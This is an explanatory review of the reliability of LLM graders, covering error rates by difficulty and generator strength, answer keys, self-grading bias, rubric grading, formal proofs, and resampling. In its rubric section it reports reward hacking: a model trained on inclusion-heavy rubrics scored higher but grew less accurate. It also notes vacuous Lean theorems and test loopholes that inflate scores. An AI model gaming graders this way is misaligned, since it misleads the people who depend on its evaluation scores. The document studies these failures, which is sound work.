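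In one of the hard problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two restores the match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o, the grader, calculated 1/5 and marked 1/3 as incorrect.

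This habit of solving the problem first can explain why difficulty affects the TPR but not the rate at which graders reject wrong responses. Suppose a grader accepts only responses that match its own answer. On easy problems its answer is usually right, and so are its verdicts. When its answer is wrong, it rejects every correct response, so the TPR falls. But it still rejects most wrong responses, because they also differ from its answer, and it accepts one only if the generator made the same mistake.

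A grader and a response are more likely to make the same mistake when there are few possible answers. If a question has three options and the grader picks B when the answer is A, it accepts B and rejects A and C. Its TPR on that question is 0. If the wrong responses are evenly split between B and C, its TNR is 0.5 and Youden's J is −0.5, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that graders performed worse than chance on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

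Mistakes in the grader's own solution cause only some wrong rejections. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check GPT-4o's grading for such mistakes, and found them in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. In some of the other cases, the grader may have rejected a lucky guess. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right answers on hard multiple-choice questions than on easy ones. Rejecting a lucky guess because the reasoning is bad is defensible, but Zhou and colleagues count it as a false negative because they judge correctness only by the final answer.

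### Stronger generators and accepted errors

The strength of the generator, by contrast, changed the TNR a lot and the TPR only a little. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest in the study. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Most graders accepted over 70% of correct responses from weak generators, and the share approached 100% for strong ones.

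Strong models might make their mistakes on harder problems. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and used the same number of wrong responses from each model.

The errors are different, as one of the easier problems shows. Two people each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2, with probability 1/36, or if both pick an odd prime, with probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

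Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one with an odd sum. It then added all the probabilities, got 1 and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the response and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o made a single mistake early on, claiming that both numbers must be odd. The rest of its reasoning was consistent and led to 25/36. The same grader repeated GPT-4o's claim in its explanation and accepted the answer.

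The grader could solve the problem, but when it read a fluent solution, it followed its reasoning instead of working the problem out. To see whether this case was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these obvious mistakes.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect, because some of a strong model's supposed errors may be correct answers, but they can't explain most of the 83%. Even if 30% of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors were correct and the grader accepted all of them, it would still have accepted 76% of the real errors.

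### A higher false positive rate with a lower wrong share

A much higher false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that more of the accepted answers are wrong, because a strong generator makes fewer mistakes. The table applies the two measured TNRs to 1,000 responses. The TPR of 0.95 and the generators' accuracies are invented for illustration.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator | Strong generator on harder problems |
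|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before grading | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 83% | 83% |
| Correct and accepted | 475 | 760 | 475 |
| Wrong and accepted | 160 | 166 | 415 |
| Accuracy of accepted responses | 75% | 82% | 53% |
| Wrong share of accepted responses | 25% | 18% | 47% |

Grading raises the weak generator's accuracy by 25 points and the strong one's by only 2. The strong generator makes 200 mistakes instead of 500, but the grader accepts about the same number of mistakes from each. The strong generator's accepted responses are still more reliable, so a developer who switches to it gets better results even though the grader barely helps.

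The last column is the main concern because people tend to give better models harder work. If the work gets hard enough that the strong model is right only half the time, and the grader's error rates stay the same, nearly half of the accepted responses are wrong, compared with a quarter for the weak model.

Zhou and colleagues saw the shrinking benefit in practice when GPT-4o graded two Gemma models on 181 moderately difficult mathematics problems. The 27-billion-parameter model initially led the 9-billion-parameter model by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points among the responses that GPT-4o accepted.

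### The grader's own ability

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at grading them too. Zhou and colleagues measured grading with balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR, which is 0.5 for a grader that guesses. Across all problems it rose almost in a straight line with the grader's own pass rate. The relationship was different within each level of difficulty:

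- **Hard problems**, which models solved 10% to 30% of the time: balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65. On problems in the upper half of this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their balanced accuracy was nearly the same.
- **Medium problems**, solved 40% to 50% of the time: better solvers were consistently better graders, with a correlation above 0.9.
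- **Easy problems**, solved at least 80% of the time: the best solvers differed widely as graders. On the very easiest, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

On hard problems, even the best of these models often had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the one it was grading. All the strong models can solve the easy problems, so they differ in whether they detect a subtle mistake in someone else's argument, as in the problem with the primes.

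A stronger grader helps most on problems of medium difficulty. GPT-4o was a much better grader than Qwen2.5-7B overall, but the two improved accuracy by similar amounts, at most about 10 points, on the hardest problems, on the easiest ones and on responses from strong generators.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed to evaluate that model by more than half. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that judges rarely save human labels on MMLU-Pro.

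### Reasoning models and other recent graders

The main experiments included no reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Zhou and colleagues repeated the grading with two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Both still accepted more correct responses as problems got easier and caught fewer errors from stronger generators. Unlike in the main experiments, TNR also rose on easier problems, so the longer reasoning seems to have helped the models find errors in work they could follow.

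The two main effects also held in mathematics with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without extended reasoning, and with two other prompts. One of these prompts told the grader to solve the problem before reading the response critically, but strong generators' errors were still harder to catch.

All these tests used responses from the same 15 older generators, so none of them paired a current grader with a current generator. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did poorly as judges in the study by Choi and colleagues, which suggests that the problem persists when both are current.

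Grader size still matters mainly for catching errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open-weight models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than frontier models did. (The paper calls an accepted flawed proof a false negative.) The two groups' rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Small models sometimes repeated a flawed step word for word and approved it, much as the Qwen grader did with the primes.

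Small models can find many of these errors if the prompt directs them to look. GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of 140 reasoning errors with a set of 12 prompts, where an error counted as found if any one prompt exposed it. A developer who rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced an objection would probably also reject many valid proofs.

Recent models can also err by rejecting valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 of them, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check an AI agent's work instead of giving verdicts themselves. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Many were too strict, like the tests that agents wrote for repository patches. Models seem to reject too much when they have to write their criteria in advance, and to accept too much when they read a persuasive solution.

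### What an answer key changes

If graders fail because they don't know the answer, giving them the answer should help most on the questions they can't solve. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. One question, on how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, requires both arithmetic and knowledge of an accounting standard.

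Six models answered the questions, and people labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the responses, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

The table gives the graders' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

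| Grader | Questions it got right: no key | Questions it got right: expert's key | Questions it got wrong: no key | Questions it got wrong: expert's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a key, every grader was close to chance on the questions it had answered incorrectly. With a key, the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. Kappa also depends on how many responses in a group are correct, so a higher kappa on questions GPT-4o can't answer would not show that it grades them better. Comparing the same questions with and without a key avoids that problem.

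Having a grader write its own answer key first doesn't replace a key written by an expert. Krumdick and colleagues tried this in a second task, where the grader had to pick the correct one of two responses. With its own key, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others, where its key was wrong. Without a key, its kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was 0.30.

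Whether an answer key is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders had an average kappa of 0.69 with expert keys and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as keys. With no key, it was 0.46. With keys that people had deliberately made wrong, it fell to 0.21, mainly because the graders rejected correct responses. A developer can therefore let a model draft the keys if a person checks them. Checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 keys that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

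An answer key still helps in more recent work. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw only the answer, 0.852 when it also had relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had a reference answer instead. With the reference answer, it wrongly rejected 4.4% of correct answers, which implies that it accepted about 12% of wrong ones. According to the paper, part of the advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

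A reference can increase false positives when many outputs are acceptable. The same paper tested judges on summaries, giving them one good summary as a reference. The judges then objected to more sentences that contained no error, apparently because those sentences weren't in the reference. The increase was small and statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

### Grading one's own model or family

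Krumdick and colleagues found that graders had a higher false positive rate on their own responses than on other models' responses, whatever answer key they received. The gap was largest when graders had no key or one they had written themselves. An expert's key reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the question with 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems. They compared how models graded their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3), and answers from models in other families. They measured the benefit as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier example, that would be 25 points for the weak generator and 2 for the strong one.

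The benefit was largest when models graded answers from other model families and smallest when they graded their own. Models that were better at solving problems had higher false positive rates on their own answers and those of their family, but slightly lower rates on other families' answers. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own in wording and content.

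Training for reasoning widened the gap. It raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points but made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for mistakes, the remaining ones are those it tends to miss, so asking it to look again adds little.

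Some of the disadvantage of self-grading probably comes from the generator's strength. A strong model grading itself is checking a strong generator, whose errors are hard for any model to catch, while its average over other families includes many weak models. Resemblance between grader and generator is also hard to separate from strength, because two strong models are likely to write similar solutions.

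A cleaner comparison has several models grade the same outputs, including the model that wrote them. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of real and fake academic citations, includes 90 fakes that GPT-5.1 generated. GPT-5.1 detected 65.6% of them, while two other models detected 72.2% and 73.0%. This gap is consistent with models being worse at grading their own outputs, but it amounts to six or seven citations, and the three models may also differ in general ability. The other two models also did worse on these fakes than on those made by altering existing citations, of which they detected 87% to 94%.

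Using a grader from a different family is a sensible precaution because it costs little, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from the difference in family. A different family doesn't guarantee independent errors either. (How far several graders share the same errors matters for panels.)

### Whether checking is easier than solving

Arguments for model-based grading often rely on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true for some problems. Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Similarly, it is much easier to multiply the prime factors of a large number to check the result than to find them.

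The advantage depends on the problem having a quick test that doesn't require the solution. Questions of fact usually lack one. To check that a treaty dates from 1648, a grader has to know the date or look it up, just as it would to answer the question. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that grading brought the largest improvements on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and smaller ones on general knowledge and science questions.

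They also found little benefit for matrix multiplication and attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product. However, Freivalds' algorithm is such a shortcut. To test whether A × B = C, a program multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers, which takes far fewer operations on large matrices than repeating the multiplication. The graders presumably didn't use it. Many problems have an easy check in principle, but it helps only if the grader applies it, and the graders in Zhou and colleagues' experiment often tried to solve the problem again instead.

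In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge answers to them. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time, which gave 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. A judge had to pick the correct response in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and an inconsistent choice counted as wrong. The models also tried to solve the same problems.

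| Model | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged correctly | Code: solved | Code: judged correctly | All: solved | All: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

Overall, the models judged responses about as accurately as they solved problems. This is a poor result for judging, because a judge that picked a response at random and kept to its choice would score 50%, while random guessing solves almost no mathematics or programming problems. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in code, though the code result rests on only 42 problems. To reject a program without running it, a judge has to think of an input that makes it fail, and such inputs can be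 hard to find even for a system built to look for them.

The difficulty with code was also specific to those models. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, judged all 42 code pairs correctly at its highest setting, and 81% of all pairs. Scores have continued to rise since. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3 judged 93.5% of a held-out set of JudgeBench pairs correctly and Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 71.4%.

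These scores don't mean that current models would reject 90% of wrong answers in ordinary use. A judge that knows one of two responses is right can compare them and examine the first point where they differ, but a grader with a single response can't. The JudgeBench pairs also contain mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, and a current generator's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Tan and colleagues found an early sign of this with a second set of pairs, made from the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger solver than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 54% on these pairs, compared with 57% on the pairs made from its own responses.

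Claude's own score fell much further, from 64% to 45%. Self-preference doesn't explain the drop, because Claude wrote both responses in each pair of the second set. That set consists of questions Claude answered inconsistently, just as the first consists of questions GPT-4o answered inconsistently. A model that can't reliably solve a problem has trouble recognising which of its own attempts succeeded.

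## Expert work: rubrics, proofs and research proposals

Unlike the problems in the last section, a medical explanation, a mathematical proof or a research plan has no short answer to compare with a key, so experts have to judge the whole thing. They often disagree, so a grader's error rate depends on whose judgement is used as the ground truth.

### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric divides the judgement into criteria, each with a weight, and the grader decides whether a response meets each one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that also covers faults a response should avoid:

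score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose someone on a blood thinner asks whether to take ibuprofen, and a doctor has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller and explains why it is safer | 3 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 |
| Fault: claims that a low dose is always safe | 4 |

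One response gives the warning, recommends a pharmacist, avoids the fault, and mentions paracetamol without explaining why it is safer. It should score 11 out of 14, or 0.79, but a grader that accepts the mention alone gives it 14. That is a false positive on one criterion, although the response as a whole is neither right nor wrong. Error rates for rubric graders are therefore usually calculated per criterion rather than per response.

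### Error rates against a panel of models

Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade a small Qwen model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They checked these grades against the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, gave 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on the medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on the science rubrics.

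These percentages are shares of all verdicts, not false positive and false negative rates as defined earlier. Converting them to those rates requires knowing what share of the criteria the answers actually met. In another sample from the study, the Qwen model's answers earned about 30% of the available weight, so the last three columns of the table assume that the answers in this sample met 30% of the criteria.

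| Grader, medical rubrics | Wrongly credited, share of all verdicts | Wrongly refused, share of all verdicts | FPR | False negative rate | Wrong share of credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 23% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 53% | 3% | 56% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the published figures that rubric graders' errors are mostly false positives. GPT-4o-mini made more false positives than false negatives on the medical rubrics, but it also had more chances to make them, because more criteria were unmet than met. Its false negative rate is higher than its false positive rate unless the answers met more than 40% of the criteria. On the science rubrics, the same 30% assumption gives a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 15%.

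The panel consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. Some of its disagreements with the panel, which were counted as its errors, may therefore be the panel's errors.

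Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so the models seem to agree with each other more than with the experts. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different answers and different statistics. The models may share mistakes, but inconsistent expert labels would also produce this gap. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's agreement with the experts is in the range that other studies report between human graders.

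### Disputed criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects criteria on which models disagree. The criteria test whether a response follows instructions about content, format or tone, so grading them requires care more than expertise. Four models graded every criterion, and the researchers discarded those on which all four agreed. The models then graded the disputed criteria again, one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy subset. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard subset.

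On the hard subset, the balanced accuracy of 12 graders ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. Guessing would give 50%. Gupta and Joshi give the number of graders as 18, but six of those were tested only on the easy subset. o3 may have had an advantage because it helped produce the labels, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 73.55%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.04%.

Pan and colleagues selected the hard criteria because they caused disagreement, so the low scores don't show how graders perform on ordinary ones. In a separate set of 506 criteria that people had labelled, the four models were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. Two annotators who checked 160 of the benchmark's labels agreed with 85% of them, so even a grader that always matched the annotators would score well below 100%.

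On the disputed criteria that Pan and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4% when it graded all of a response's criteria at once without explanation, and 82.2% when it graded them separately and gave its reasons first. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate grading on medical criteria, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. The two results are compatible if most criteria, unlike the disputed ones, are easy enough to grade in a batch.

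The choice of grader can also change a model's score. With batch grading and no explanations, GPT-4o gave one set of responses 80% and GPT-5.1 gave the same set 55%. Separate grading with explanations reduced the gap among three graders from 25 points to 12.

### A wrong verdict or a wrong criterion

When a grader credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, a better grader can fix the error. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 such cases, in which the whole panel rejected a credit, and had language models sort them by cause:

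- **Incomplete (36.0%):** the response meets only part of the criterion, like the one that names paracetamol without explaining why.
- **Implied (34.6%):** the response never makes the required point, but the grader infers it from the context.
- **Imprecise (29.4%):** the response covers a related point or the general topic, but not the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same.

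Some of these cases depend on how the rubric is worded. The grading prompt treats a list after "such as" or "including" as examples, so a response needs to mention only one of them. A doctor who writes the criterion "warns of side effects, including bleeding and kidney damage" may want both, but a grader that follows the prompt will accept either.

A better grader can't fix a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the Qwen model to score well on medical rubrics, then had the three panel models compare its answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

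The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. A rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain, but not every mistake it might make. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, where 76.1% of the weight rewards including something.

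The comparison without rubrics also had a standard, because its prompt included instructions to rate conciseness and relevance and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The experiment shows that this standard conflicts with the rubrics, but another panel of models can't determine which one a patient or doctor would choose.

Writing rubrics more carefully should help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0 with rubrics written without them. Blockers like those in FrontierCode's rubrics would also prevent credit on other criteria from offsetting a serious fault.

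### Written proofs and formal proofs

In a proof problem, the question usually states the conclusion, so a grader has to check the steps. It also has to decide how much detail the writer may leave out. Olympiad markers give each proof up to 7 points, so a grader's false positive rate depends on whether a score of 6 counts as correct in the ground truth. In the comparison described earlier, small open-weight models accepted more flawed proofs than frontier models did.

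A formal proof leaves no such room for judgement. The author writes the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier survey's argument that a model can't trick a proof checker. That is a fair claim about the steps, but the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

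Suppose the problem is to show that the cube of a negative whole number is negative, and someone translates it into Lean like this:

```
theorem cube_neg (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 3 < 0
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0, so the condition `n < 0` can never hold, and a theorem about numbers that don't exist is true whatever it concludes. Lean's kernel therefore accepts a one-line proof that contains nothing about cubes. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, which includes the negative whole numbers, would make the statement mean what the author intended.

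A mistranslation can also make a true claim impossible to prove. The equation n − 1 + 1 = n holds for every whole number, but Lean replaces negative results with 0 when it subtracts natural numbers, so the left side is 1 when n = 0.

An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found faults that raise scores, such as empty statements and loopholes in the test software, and faults that lower them, such as unprovable statements. The audit reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proven mechanically. The total counts findings, so it is not an error rate for theorems.

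The risk is greater when a model translates each answer as part of the check. The survey cites one such system with a precision of 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements, so these errors probably came from mistranslations or faults in the answer key. A person can still check a formal proof with much less work than a written one, because they only need to read the statement.

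### TASTE: predicting experts' preferences

No program can check whether a research project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can at least predict which proposals experts prefer. The proposals are for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The researchers built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of which it had derived from real proposals.
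2. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own.
3. The four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten comparisons.

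This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The scores agreed with the preferences on 77% of the 85 pairs where this comparison was possible.

Accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60% among 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above the range that guessing would normally produce, though only narrowly. If all 19 models had guessed at random on every pair, there would still have been a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. But pure luck is less likely because Fable 5's accuracy also rose with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time.

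### How far the experts agreed

The 77% applies only to pairs selected for a clear preference. Across all pairs, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on 53% before discussion, hardly more than chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement after discussion reached 68% only for strongly confident preferences.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better preparation could remove these causes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality matter. Experiments could resolve some of the disputes about facts, but careful researchers can still weigh importance and novelty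 differently, and in those cases there may be no correct answer.

Suppose for the moment that every pair does have one, and that each expert independently gets it right with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each expert's accuracy, *a*, is 0.87, so a perfect grader would match the labels 87% of the time. Applying the pass-rate correction to Fable 5's 60% gives (0.60 − 0.13) ÷ (0.87 − 0.13), or about 64%. Noisy labels therefore explain little of the gap between the model and the experts on these pairs. On unselected pairs, where agreement was 53%, the same formula gives each expert an accuracy of only 62%.

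A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Longer study might have changed some of the researchers' labels as well as the models' answers.

Part of the models' difficulty came from the task's format. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original question, but the models often judged by the question anyway. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

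### Newer models and other standards

Sarah Wang reran the TASTE benchmark in November 2026. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On problems with known answers, better solvers were usually better graders, but neither set of TASTE results shows a similar improvement with newer models. The benchmark could easily miss a moderate improvement. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin around a score is about 10 points either way, and wider in practice because the same proposals appear repeatedly.

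A model that scored below about 40% would be reliably worse than chance. Its preferences would still be informative, because reversing them would match the experts' preferences more often than not. Such a model might, for example, consistently reward something the experts had been told to ignore.

Other benchmarks avoid expert preferences. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. But citations also reflect fashion and the authors' reputations, and they don't exist for a proposal that nobody has carried out.

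*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results as the standard. A model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems and designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE. TasteVal fixes the problems in advance, and the model can correct a bad idea after seeing an experiment fail. A grader of proposals has to predict which problem is worth the effort before anyone has run an experiment, and its score depends on ten researchers whose predictions often differed.

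## Filtering, combining and training with imperfect checks

The error rates so far describe single verdicts. Software uses those verdicts to pick one output from many, to require that an output pass several checks, or to train a model. An FPR that is tolerable for one of these uses can be far too high for another.

### Sampling until something passes

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model would give 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the check would accept 495 of the wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or 17%, would be correct. If the software keeps sampling and submits the first answer that passes, that answer has the same 17% chance of being correct however many attempts it took, because a rejected attempt doesn't change what the next one is likely to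 contain.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within *N* attempts:

chance = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the share of attempts that are correct and accepted (0.01), and *s* is the share that are accepted, whether correct or not (0.0595). The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt is accepted. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the expression approaches *a* ÷ *s*, or about 0.17.

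| Attempts allowed | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing accepted | Correct answer submitted with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 38.1% | 54.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 16.0% | 79.3% | 4.7% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.2% | 63.4% |

The FPR would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of the submitted answers to this problem to be right. False negatives also lower this share if the check accepts some wrong answers. If the check with the 5% FPR also rejected half of the correct answers, the 17% would fall to 9%. With a check that never accepts a wrong answer, false negatives only mean that more attempts are needed.

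Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and the much larger EvalPlus suites as the ground truth. For some weak models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of sampling would let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

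Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as more prone to false positives, meaning that a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong. The FPR as defined in this reference, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, is higher for stronger models. Iyengar calculated it from the same HumanEval data and found that the original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more likely to be correct because it writes far fewer wrong ones.

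### When to stop sampling

When a model retries each problem until an answer is accepted, answers accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, because the easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple simulation of this from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It assumes that 58% of problems are easy and solved in 87% of attempts, while the rest are hard and solved in 13%. It also assumes that the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Under these assumptions, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

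If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is not worth making, even if it costs nothing to run. Stroebl and colleagues tested real samples from four models, with the harm set at four times the benefit, and found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. When the harm was set high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that the more attempts an accepted answer had taken, the more likely it was to be wrong. LLM judges underestimated the problem. Developers who sample heavily to get training data for hard problems will therefore collect many wrong answers.

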